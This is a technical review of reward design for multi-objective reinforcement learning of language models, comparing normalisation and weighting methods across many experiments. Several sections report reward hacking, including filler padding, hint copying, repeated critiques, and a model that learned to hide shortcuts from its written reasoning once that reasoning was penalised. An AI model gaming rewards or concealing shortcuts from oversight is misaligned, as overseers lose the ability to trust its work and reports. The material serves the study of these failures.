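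In a more direct test of scale, Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each translation reward once, on older data, and used these fixed values throughout training instead of each group's own. The model did not sacrifice accuracy for readability, and it performed only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than standardising within every group. However, fixed values require a separate pass over the data beforehand, and they warn that training can become unstable when the rewards' statistics differ between kinds of text.

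## How do models exploit the easier reward, and which reward designs prevent it?

Normalising rewards before or after adding them doesn't change which behaviours are rewarded. If a wrong answer can earn reward for being short or tidy, training may favour short or tidy wrong answers under either method. Developers have tried giving the easy reward a smaller weight and granting it only when the answer is correct.

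### Reward hacking, trade-offs and stalls

A survey of reward models, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes reward hacking as exploiting a flaw in the reward or the task description to score higher without doing the intended task. Whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on whether it defeats the purpose of the reward. When a length limit makes a model answer more briefly but solve fewer problems, the result is a trade-off, because the length reward has worked as intended. The four-token summaries on XSum were closer to a hack, because they scored well on faithfulness while no longer summarising anything.

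*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists but fails once the researchers close it. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems whose prompts contained a hint. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when the hint was missing or replaced.

Identifying reward hacking requires a clear statement of the task's purpose. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, to play chess in a test of its "ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that excluded outside help, it used the engine in none of five games. The model may have used the engine earlier because of how it interpreted an ambiguous request.

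### A summariser that filled its limit with numbers

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was $-|20 - \text{length}|$, so a 20-character summary earned 0 and a 100-character one earned −80. Because the reward depended only on length, a model could have earned the maximum by writing twenty full stops.

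Before training had covered 1% of the dataset, the model was answering every post with about 256 characters of random numbers, which reached the token limit. Each response received a reward of about −236. All eight responses in a group had the same length, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving.

The model scored worse than an ordinary short summary would have, so this wasn't reward hacking, despite the post's title. It collapsed to the point where the outputs in each group all received the same reward, and the post doesn't establish what first pushed it towards long outputs.

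The model kept producing nonsense despite the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty was the only part of the objective still acting, and the measured drift soon fell to about 0.05 per token. The penalty probably failed because after a few random digits the starting model also predicts more digits, so most tokens receive almost no penalty. Over 256 tokens, an average drift of 0.05 still adds up to 12.8, which is enough for the trained model to make such a text hundreds of thousands of times more likely than the starting model does.

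The post suggests a larger model, a better prompt, a lower token limit, a stronger drift penalty or a second model that penalises incoherent text. It doesn't test any of them.

### A protein model that never learned the easy part

Song (2026), in *Teaching a Protein LLM with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct to judge the quality of predicted protein structures. The reward had four parts, including a small bonus for answering in the required JSON format. One version of the model read each protein as a string of letters. Another received numerical descriptions from a protein model, ESM-3, through a small connecting network. The table shows the average reward for each part.

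| Part of the reward | Maximum | Letters only | With ESM-3 | With ESM-3, connecting network frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alignment | 0.4 | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Numerical accuracy | 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Quality category | 0.3 | 0.197 | 0.104 | 0.164 |
| Format | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.065 | 0.095 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.832 | 0.582 | 0.774 |

The second version stalled for a technical reason, so changing the reward weights would probably not have fixed it. If it had been hacking the format reward, it would have had a high format score and low scores elsewhere, but it scored lowest on all four parts, and its format score stayed at 65% of the maximum. Song found that the connecting network received all the gradient and the trainable part of the language model received almost none. Freezing the connecting network sent the gradient to the language model, and the format score rose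 to 95%.

### Padding, extra points and the wrong box

Length rewards have produced clearer hacks. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports using a length reward to encourage models to reason for longer. The models earned the full reward by writing coherent but useless filler to reach the target length and then guessing the answer.

An added reward can also prevent padding. *How2Everything* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models to write step-by-step instructions, with a pass-or-fail judgement of quality as a reward. Without a length reward, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 and wrote 1.34 times as many tokens as the reference instructions. With a reward for matching the reference length, it scored 43.5 and wrote about as many tokens as the reference. When the length reward was added for the 8-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 67.0 to 48.6 and its length ratio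 fell from 1.53 to 1.00.

The paper calls the longer outputs verbosity hacking, but the scores alone can't confirm this, because longer instructions may be more complete. The runs without the length reward were also preliminary. Asking people to compare the outputs while ignoring length would help settle how much of the lost score came from padding.

*RLAR* (2026) reports what it calls format hacking on Qwen3-8B. Three models, each trained with a different learned reward model, scored 0.00 on GSM8K because they put their answers in boxes when the instructions asked for hash signs. They had evidently ignored an instruction that the reward didn't enforce. The scores are weak evidence about their arithmetic, since a correct number in a box would also have scored zero.

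### Lowering the weight of the easy reward

Liu and colleagues tested two ways to give accuracy priority over a 4,000-token length limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights from 1.0 down to 0.25, keeping the accuracy weight at 1. They then repeated the runs with a conditioned length reward, which the model earned only if its answer was also correct. The table gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of over-length responses in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of responses were over the limit.

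| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

With the plain reward, halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often the model went over the limit. Liu and colleagues saw a clear increase only when they lowered the weight to 0.25, and at least 95% of responses still stayed within the limit. They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward regardless of its weight.

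The length weights may have been too high. On AIME, plain GRPO with equal weights lowered the model's accuracy by 5.2 points and raised the share of its responses within the length limit by 83.5 points. That trade raises the weighted total whenever the length weight is above about 0.06, and the lowest weight tested was four times that. This is only a rough guide, because the model trained on other problems and GRPO doesn't maximise the weighted total exactly. But it suggests that the model was making a trade that the rewards favoured, and that a much smaller weight might have changed its behaviour.

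Normalisation can also cancel a reward's weight. *Mental-R1* (2026) points out that, under group-wise normalisation, the relative weight of two rewards matters only in groups where both vary. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two of them are too long. GRPO gives each long answer −1.73 and each short one +0.58, whether the length weight is 1 or 0.01. Lowering the weight therefore doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief on questions the model can't solve. In GDPO, normalising within each group doesn't cancel the weight, but normalising across the batch would if length were the only reward that varied anywhere in the batch.

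### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

With $C$ for correctness and $L$ for staying within the limit, both 0 or 1, the two designs are

$$R_{\text{plain}} = C + wL, \qquad R_{\text{conditioned}} = C + wCL = C\,(1 + wL).$$

A short wrong answer earns $w$ if a brevity reward with weight $w$ is added to the accuracy reward, but nothing if the two are multiplied. Multiplying also works for the format reward, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it so that a well-formatted wrong answer scores about as badly as a poorly formatted one.

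Making the format reward conditional on a correct answer restores the signal in the earlier group of eight, where one correct untagged answer and seven wrong tagged ones all got an advantage of zero. None of the eight now earns the format reward, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, under either method (before GDPO's batch step).

Giving the length reward only to correct answers also makes the length limit more lenient on hard questions. Suppose the weights are equal and 90% of responses are short, whether right or wrong. A long correct answer earns 1 in both designs, but the group average differs. With the plain reward, the average is 0.9 plus the share of correct answers, so GRPO makes long correct answers less likely on any question the model solves more than 10% of the time. With the conditioned reward, this happens only on questions the model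 solves more than 53% of the time.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, conditioning raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% at equal weights, but the share of over-length responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The accuracy gain is about 1.4 problems out of 30, apparently from one training run per setting, so it is weak evidence by itself.

The full set of runs is more convincing, with the conditioned reward raising average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by about 1.6 to 2.2 points in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GRPO with equal weights, which averaged 68.3% with both designs. Liu and colleagues' claim that GRPO fails to turn the looser limit into accuracy holds only at that weight. With a weight of 0.25, conditioned GRPO averaged 70.6%, slightly above conditioned GDPO with equal weights, although it exceeded the limit far more often.

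The model also responded more to changes in the weight once the reward was conditioned. With GRPO, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 raised the share of over-length AIME responses from 29.2% to 51.2%, with an increase at each reduction. With GDPO, the share rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then hardly changed.

It is unclear whether conditioning improves the trade-off between accuracy and length or only loosens the length limit. Every conditioned run produced more long responses than the matching plain run, and longer responses are often more accurate on hard problems. A plain reward with a weight below 0.06, or with a higher token limit, might reach the same accuracy with the same number of long responses.

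*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that models gave shorter and more accurate answers when only correct responses earned the length reward than when all responses did. According to the paper, this is because letting wrong answers earn the reward gives a short wrong answer and a long correct one about the same score, which weakens the incentive to shorten correct answers. Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect on length, so the effect probably depends on how the length reward is defined.

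### Where conditioning fails

When a format reward is given only for correct answers, a model learns nothing from it in a group with no correct answers, because well-formatted and badly formatted answers score the same. At 2% accuracy, 85% of groups of eight have no correct answers. Han and colleagues' Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned its layout from the small reward for readable wrong answers. With a conditioned format reward, it would have had almost nothing to learn from at that stage.

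Giving a format reward only for correct answers is pointless if the answer extractor already requires the format. Every answer scored as correct then has the right format, so the extra reward only multiplies the accuracy reward by a constant, which GRPO's normalisation removes.

Reversing the condition, so that accuracy is rewarded only when the format is right, can be worse for a model that rarely produces that format. If 5% of responses have the right format, 20% have the correct answer, and the two are independent, only 1% earn the accuracy reward.

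Conditioned length rewards have a different problem on easy questions. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer in its group, $1-\lambda$ for a longer correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $p$ of the group is correct and a share $q$ of those answers is short, every long correct answer gets a negative advantage when

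$$1-\lambda < p\,\big[1-\lambda(1-q)\big].$$

The report used $\lambda = 0.5$. If half the correct answers count as short, the long correct answers get a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the group is correct. In a group of eight with three short correct answers, three long correct answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are +1.12, −0.16 and −1.44 respectively. If all eight are correct and half are long, each long answer gets −1, the same as a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are wrong. In a Metis model specialised in mathematics and science, this effect made correct derivations longer than 1,240 tokens less likely.

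The proposed remedy replaces any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero. Short correct answers still become more likely and wrong ones less likely, but training no longer penalizes long correct answers. Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward can also give long correct answers a negative advantage. With equal weights and half the correct answers over the length limit, this again happens when more than two thirds of all answers are correct. Lowering the length weight to 0.25 raises that threshold to 89%, which may help explain why the weight mattered more with the conditioned reward.

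Conditioning also doesn't guarantee that a model uses extra length well. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* proposes giving its length bonus only for correct answers, to stop the models from writing filler. This reduces the incentive to write filler but doesn't remove it, because on a task with two possible answers, a model that writes filler and guesses still gets the bonus half the time.

### Partial credit

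Partial credit helps when fully correct answers are rare. In Jayadas and colleagues' search experiment, it raised accuracy on all three seeds. But a model may find a way to collect partial credit without getting closer to a correct answer.

Liu and colleagues' tool-calling reward gives partial credit. It adds up matches for the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values, then rescales the sum to lie between −3 and 3. For one call with two parameters, the maximum sum is 4. A call with the right tool and parameter names but two wrong values scores 2, which rescales to a reward of 0. One correct value raises the reward to 1.5, and two raise it to 3. Each correction earns more, even if the call is still useless in practice, and only an exact match earns the maximum.

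*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports two ways a model exploited partial credit. The project trained the model to criticise answers and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics. At first the reward was recall, the share of the human points that the model covered. Extra points weren't penalised, so the model made far too many, and its benchmark results got worse although the reward rose.

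The project then tried F1, which also takes into account the share of the model's points that match. Late in a longer run, the model began to repeat the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final judgement fell. Repetition could raise F1 if the scorer counted every copy of a point. In a hypothetical case where human critics made four points and the model makes one that matches and one that doesn't, its F1 is 0.33. Repeating the matching point nine more times would raise its precision from 50% to 91% and its F1 to 0.39. The project responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

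Another safeguard is to reward good reasoning only if the final result is correct. Posterior-GRPO, a code generation method mentioned in the survey of reward models, rewards the reasoning only when the program runs successfully.

### Staged rewards

A staged reward changes what the model must do to earn it as training proceeds. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) shortens the target length over time, so that the model can first reason at length and then learn to be brief. The reward is a weighted sum of correctness, length and format, so a wrong answer of the right length still earns some reward at every stage.

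A conditioned reward creates a similar schedule without preset timing. On a question the model never solves, the conditioned length reward is always zero. It takes effect once the model starts answering correctly, which happens sooner on easy questions. In Liu and colleagues' runs, this reduced the early drop in accuracy to a slight dip, after which accuracy recovered.

It makes sense to start with a small unconditional format reward and later make it conditional on a correct answer. The model can learn the layout from the unconditional reward while correct answers are still rare. Once nearly every response has the right layout, the model has little left to learn from that reward, but the reward can still cancel the advantage of a rare correct answer that is missing a tag. Making the reward conditional at that point removes the problem.

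### Does adding more rewards make training worse?

In the bachelor's thesis *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta argues for keeping rewards simple. Pradipta trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions, five times with each of three reward designs. Rewarding only accuracy and format gave 48.4% accuracy on the test set. Adding rewards for length and for avoiding repetition gave 22.8%, and three of those five runs collapsed. A third design, which also rewarded phrases such as "Step 1", gave 29.9%.

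The repeated runs make a chance result less likely, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rewards, because the weights also changed. The format weight was 0.2 in the simple design and 0.05 in the others, and the accuracy weight was different in the third design. All three designs gave no reward unless the format was right.

The length reward probably did much of the damage. It favored longer responses even when they were wrong: a wrong answer's score rose from −0.9 for an empty response to −0.1 at 500 tokens. The length reward's weight was only 0.1, but when all six answers in a group were wrong and correctly formatted, only length and repetition varied, and GRPO's normalization made those small differences count as much as large ones. At 20% accuracy, at least 26% of groups contain no correct answer. Pradipta found that the collapsed models wrote long responses with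 little content, which fits this explanation. Giving the length reward only for correct answers would have tested it.

Liu and colleagues' coding experiment is a cleaner test because they added a third reward, for programs that run without errors, and changed nothing else. A program could earn it even if it failed its tests. On four benchmarks, the share of programs with errors fell by 3.8 to 10.7 points. With GRPO, the change in the test pass rate ranged from −0.7 to +2.4 points, while with GDPO the pass rate fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. The third reward caused no collapse under either method. These figures appear to come from single runs.

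The best evidence that extra rewards can do serious harm is still Lu and Jiang's comparison of separate and combined rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their clarity and conciseness rewards also gave credit to wrong answers. *CorrGRPO*, by contrast, used seven rewards and improved small coding models. The number of rewards seems to matter less than how much reward a wrong answer can get.

### Penalising what the model writes

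Some developers penalise a model when its written reasoning reveals a fault, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This can give the model the highest reward for cheating without mentioning it. For example, if a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the penalty for mentioning the shortcut is 1, then taking the shortcut openly earns 0, less than an honest attempt, but taking it silently earns 1.

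*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Among the cases where the model took a shortcut, the share in which it didn't mention the shortcut rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

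In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the affected run. Gemini 4 Argon is a large model, and the affected run was a small one that didn't contribute to any production model. The percentages may therefore not apply to models of a few billion parameters, but the incentive would be the same. A developer who penalises visible signs of a shortcut also needs to check for the shortcut another way, such as by closing the loophole and scoring the answer again.

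Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack its coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tried to reproduce this with open models, but found consistent hacking and wider misbehaviour in only some of its tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to hack coding problems and found that first training it on documents that presented hacking as acceptable did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

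## Can changing the weights during training, or separating the objectives, avoid the conflict?

A developer who fixes the reward weights before training has to guess how hard each reward will be to earn, and the right weights may change as the model improves. Some methods therefore adjust the weights during training, using the rewards, their gradients or their covariance with the update. Others train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies.

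### Weights that follow the rewards

The Lagrangian method treats one reward as the goal and gives each of the others a minimum to reach. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs, accuracy was the goal, and clarity and conciseness each had a target of 0.9. After every batch, the trainer updates the weight $\lambda_k$ of each constraint:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - \bar r_k)\big),$$

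where $c_k$ is the target and $\bar r_k$ the batch average. The weight rises while the model misses the target and falls once the model exceeds it. This costs almost nothing, because the trainer already has the averages.

The weights start at 0 and can take a long time to have much effect. With Lu and Jiang's step size of 0.01, a conciseness score stuck at 0.6 adds 0.003 to its weight per update, so the weight needs 300 updates to reach 0.9. The quantity used to adjust a weight also has to keep changing as the responses change. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), on video reasoning, adjusts a length weight using the average number of tokens. The length reward would not work for this once responses are within the limit, because it then stays at 1 however short they become.

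Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises the largest weighted shortfall, $\max_m \lambda_m (z_m - \bar r_m)$, where $z_m$ is the best score for objective $m$. It can select policies that no weighted sum would. In the earlier example of three reachable policies, the largest shortfall from a perfect score is 45 points for the balanced policy and 60 for each of the two lopsided ones, so this method selects the balanced policy.

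Lu and Jiang used a smooth version, in which each reward's log-weight grows by $\alpha\lambda_m(z_m - \bar r_m)$ per update and a softmax turns the log-weights into weights. It takes as little compute as the Lagrangian method, but the shortfalls $z_m - \bar r_m$ add up over the updates. With their settings, if accuracy stays at 50% and clarity at 95%, accuracy has 90 times the weight of clarity after 100 updates.

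### Weights that follow the gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes a separate gradient $g_m$ for each objective and looks for a direction that is good for all of them. It chooses the weights that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \Big\| \sum_m w_m g_m \Big\|^2, \qquad w_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

A small enough step along the weighted sum improves every objective, unless the sum is zero, in which case no direction improves them all to first order.

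That guarantee assumes exact gradients, and the resulting weights can be lopsided. When the gradients are perpendicular, each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the gradient's length. Suppose clarity and accuracy are the only two objectives, and clarity is nearly saturated, with a gradient a tenth as long as accuracy's. Clarity gets 99% of the weight.

Dynamic reward weighting, from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, uses the gradients differently:

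$$w_m \;\propto\; w_m \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\,\Big\langle g_m, \sum_k g_k\Big\rangle\Big),$$

where $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per response over its best checkpoints. Three fixed weightings reached similar accuracy (83.0% to 83.6%) but used 831 to 861 tokens. With other training settings, including a constant learning rate, the same fixed weightings used only 650 to 701 tokens in the same paper, so the learning-rate schedule may matter as much as the weights. The paper also reports limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening responses consistently lowered accuracy.

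A second method in that paper multiplies all rewards by a common factor, which is larger when a checkpoint extends the Pareto frontier. GRPO's normalisation should remove this factor, but the GRPO runs with and without it still differed by up to 1.8 points in accuracy and about 80 tokens. These differences give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

Gradient methods usually need one backward pass per objective, so three rewards take three passes. Training takes less than three times as long, though, because all the objectives share the same rollouts, and generating those is the slow part. Storing a separate 16-bit gradient for a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes about 3 gigabytes per objective. Dynamic reward weighting saves computation by taking gradients only from the model's middle layers.

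### Nine methods on small models

Lu and Jiang compared equal fixed weights with eight alternatives: the Lagrangian, Tchebycheff, MGDA and dynamic methods, plus GradNorm, Nash-MTL, FAMO and PAMA. GradNorm adjusts the weights to balance the sizes of the gradients, and Nash-MTL sets them by solving a bargaining problem between the objectives. FAMO estimates each objective's progress from its losses before and after an update, so it needs only one combined gradient. PAMA solves a problem like MGDA's on the rewards instead of the gradients. The earlier count of interfering runs covers these nine weightings and Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER.

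When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with REINFORCE, all nine methods that learned the task lost at least 10 points from their peak accuracy on MATH-500. Equal weighting lost 14 points and MGDA lost 42, perhaps because MGDA gave most of the weight to nearly saturated rewards. PAMA never learned the task. The Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods finished with the highest accuracy, about 44%, compared with 42% for COVER, but their responses were three to four times as long as COVER's.

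Those two methods reached a different trade-off but did not remove the conflict. While its other weights were still small, the Lagrangian run probably resembled training for accuracy alone. On the instruction-tuned model, clarity also fell 10 points from its peak with the Lagrangian method and 8 points with Tchebycheff.

Adjusting the weights helped more on Qwen3-1.7B, where equal weights lost 20 points and were the only weighting that showed interference. With GRPO, though, equal weights showed no interference on that model either, and COVER only matched equal weights on all three small models. All these comparisons use single runs and a test set of about 100 problems.

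Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with three seeds on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They measured helpfulness as the word count divided by 150, capped at 1, so it conflicted with conciseness.

| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 69.3% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | 75.5% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
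| Tchebycheff | 24.1% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic | 70.7% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| PAMA | 25.8% | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | 54.1% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | 67.5% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | 67.4% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | 48.5% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| COVER | 71.4% | 0.73 | 0.89 |

No method beat equal weights on all three rewards. The Lagrangian method followed the most instructions but missed its own conciseness target of 0.85. (Because the conciseness threshold is the run's own past average, a model can score well on both length rewards by first writing far too much and then cutting back to 150 words.)

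Tchebycheff collapsed to one-token responses, even though it puts more and more weight on the objective that is furthest behind. By then every response scored almost zero for helpfulness, so the helpfulness reward no longer varied within groups, and increasing its weight could not restore the training signal.

### COVER, step by step

COVER uses the covariance law as a control signal. After each batch, the trainer does the following for every reward:

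1. For each question, it measures the covariance between the reward and the weight that the update gave each rollout. That weight is the advantage multiplied by the change in the rollout's probability, with clipped tokens counted as zero.
2. It averages the result over the batch to get $c_m$, then smooths it: $\bar c_m \leftarrow 0.9\,\bar c_m + 0.1\,c_m$.
3. It compares the smoothed value with a target $c_m^*$. If $\bar c_m$ is lower, the trainer multiplies the reward's weight by $e^{0.05\,(c_m^* - \bar c_m)}$. Otherwise it leaves the weight alone.

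The weights never fall, although a reward's share of the total can shrink as other weights grow. The extra computation is negligible. A target above zero lets the trainer act before the covariance turns negative.

The table shows the effect of the accuracy target on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three seeds.

| Accuracy target | Final share of weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
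|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 0.96 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 0.98 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 0.95 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 11.7 points | 0.86 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 0.86 | 189 |

The best of the six targets, 0.40, raised final accuracy by 7.7 points, with a standard error of about 3. This closed less than half of the gap to the 53.5% the model reached when trained for accuracy alone. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the best target was chosen using results on the test problems.

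Lu and Jiang list 0.15 as their standard accuracy target, at which COVER did no better than equal weights. But in the nine-method comparison, COVER's single run on the same model lost only 4 points from its peak, which would be an unusually good result if that run used the standard target.

### Would a larger fixed weight do as well?

With a target of 0.20 or higher, the smoothed covariance never reached it, so the accuracy weight rose on every step and COVER behaved much like a preset schedule. Raising the target from 0.20 to 0.30 multiplied the final ratio of the accuracy weight to the other two combined by 1.8, and raising it from 0.30 to 0.40 multiplied the ratio by 1.8 again. The update rule gives this constant factor if the measured covariance was about the same in all three runs, in which case the feedback accounted for little of the difference between them.

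A larger fixed accuracy weight might therefore work as well, but Lu and Jiang did not test one on MATH-500. The obvious choice is a weight above half of the total, because with three rewards of 0 or 1, every correct response then outscores every wrong one, so accuracy cannot have a negative covariance with the total on any question. If the weight grew steadily in the run with a target of 0.40, it would have passed one half only about 40% of the way through. A run with the accuracy weight fixed at 0.6 would show whether the gradual increase matters.

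Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights on IFEval. With each weight fixed at its average under COVER, the model followed 67.6% of instructions, compared with 71.4% under COVER, and they infer that the timing of the changes matters. But the model trained with fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness, 0.76 compared with 0.73, so this may be another trade-off. COVER's average weights on IFEval were also within 3 percentage points of equal, so the result is weak evidence about a run in which one weight grows from 33% to 74%.

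### Where COVER fails

COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. On the MBPP programming exercises, it raised the weight on passing tests from 50% to 63% of the total, and the pass rate fell by 9.0 points instead of 14.1. Conciseness ended at 0.72 instead of 0.86.

On XSum, the summaries lost nearly half their coverage of the reference within ten steps, before the coverage weight rose above 35% of the total. The weight eventually reached 68%, but coverage still ended at 0.05, the same as with equal weights, and faithfulness was lower.

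Results on Qwen2.5-7B were erratic. A target of 0.10 gave 45.7% accuracy after 210 updates, compared with 30.7% for equal weights, and kept most of that lead. A target of 0.20 reached 48.3% but finished the full run at 27.6%. The 0.40 target, which was best for the smaller model, averaged only 16.0% after 210 updates, with a standard deviation of 28 points over three seeds. A developer therefore can't assume that a target chosen on a small model will work on a larger one.

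COVER also treats a declining reward the same as one the model has already mastered, because both have a low covariance. On safety prompts, the harmlessness reward started at 0.999, with almost no room to improve, but COVER raised its weight at every step until it reached 71% of the total weight. This did no visible damage, because a reward that barely varies has little influence whatever its weight.

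### Lowering the weight of a mastered reward

Other methods reduce the weight of a reward that is close to its maximum. SAW, from He and colleagues, weights each reward by its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. SA-MRPO, from Wang and colleagues, standardises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then multiplies its weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the batch average as a fraction of the reward's range. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group. All three use only statistics the trainer already has.

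For a reward of 0 or 1, the statistics behind these weights depend on the success rate as follows.

| Success rate | Variance | SAW | SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 7.0 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A reward that the model almost never earns has the same variance as one it almost always earns, so variance weighting cannot favour rare correct answers over equally rare missing tags. SAW and SA-MRPO can, and they also address GDPO's excessive penalty for a rare missing tag. In the earlier group of 64, with half the answers correct and one tag missing, accuracy needed more than four times the weight of format. If the whole batch looks like that group, SAW gives accuracy about 8 times the weight of format, and SA-MRPO about 13 times.

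Wang and colleagues used a correctness reward and a length reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with two or three seeds per method. The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
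| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

SAW and SA-MRPO were at least 14 points more accurate than GRPO with responses of about the same length, so longer responses don't explain their advantage. Their lead over GDPO is harder to interpret because GDPO's responses were much shorter. The 2.5-point gap between SA-MRPO and SAW is within the variation between seeds. *DVAO* reports a better trade-off than standard methods in its own experiments, but here the method ranked below GDPO.

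The conflict between length and accuracy remained on the hardest problems. The untrained model solved 50.0% of the AIME competition problems, while SA-MRPO, the best of the trained versions, solved 28.3%.

He and colleagues found much smaller effects on tool calling with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Weighting by gradients, which needs extra backward passes, gave results within 0.8 points of SAW's.

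These methods treat any reward that is far from its maximum as worth pursuing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum may not be reachable. A reward the model cannot earn would keep its full weight.

### Combining policies instead of rewards

In July 2026, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* proposed a method called PRISM, which learns one "positive" policy per reward and one "negative" policy that imitates responses failing on any reward. All of them are the same network with different prefixes, short sequences of learned vectors added to the question. At each token, the network runs once for every prefix, and PRISM combines the logits:

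$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1.$$

The trainer samples rollouts from this combined policy. It then makes a GRPO update for each positive policy. Each of these updates uses only that policy's reward and changes both the network and the prefix. For the negative policy, the trainer changes only the prefix, so the network doesn't learn the bad behaviour. After training, a developer can adjust the trade-off by changing the weights $\alpha_k$.

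The paper criticizes GDPO for still weighting the rewards implicitly and letting their gradients interfere. This criticism partly applies to PRISM. Its positive policies share the network's parameters, so an update for one reward can still disturb the others.

PRISM also derives its combined policy from a weighted sum. The policy maximises $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k$, minus a penalty for failures and for moving away from the previous policy. In the earlier example, where the only options were a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with them, weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for format would still favour the wrong answer. Separate policies may make training more effective, but the result still depends on choosing suitable weights.

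The paper tested PRISM on science questions with rewards for correctness and format.

| Model | Method | ScienceQA accuracy | GPQA accuracy | GPQA format compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Untrained | 66.6% | 29.7% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 67.9% | 28.3% | 26.3% |
| | PRISM | 69.9% | 33.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Untrained | 73.4% | 27.2% | 37.3% |
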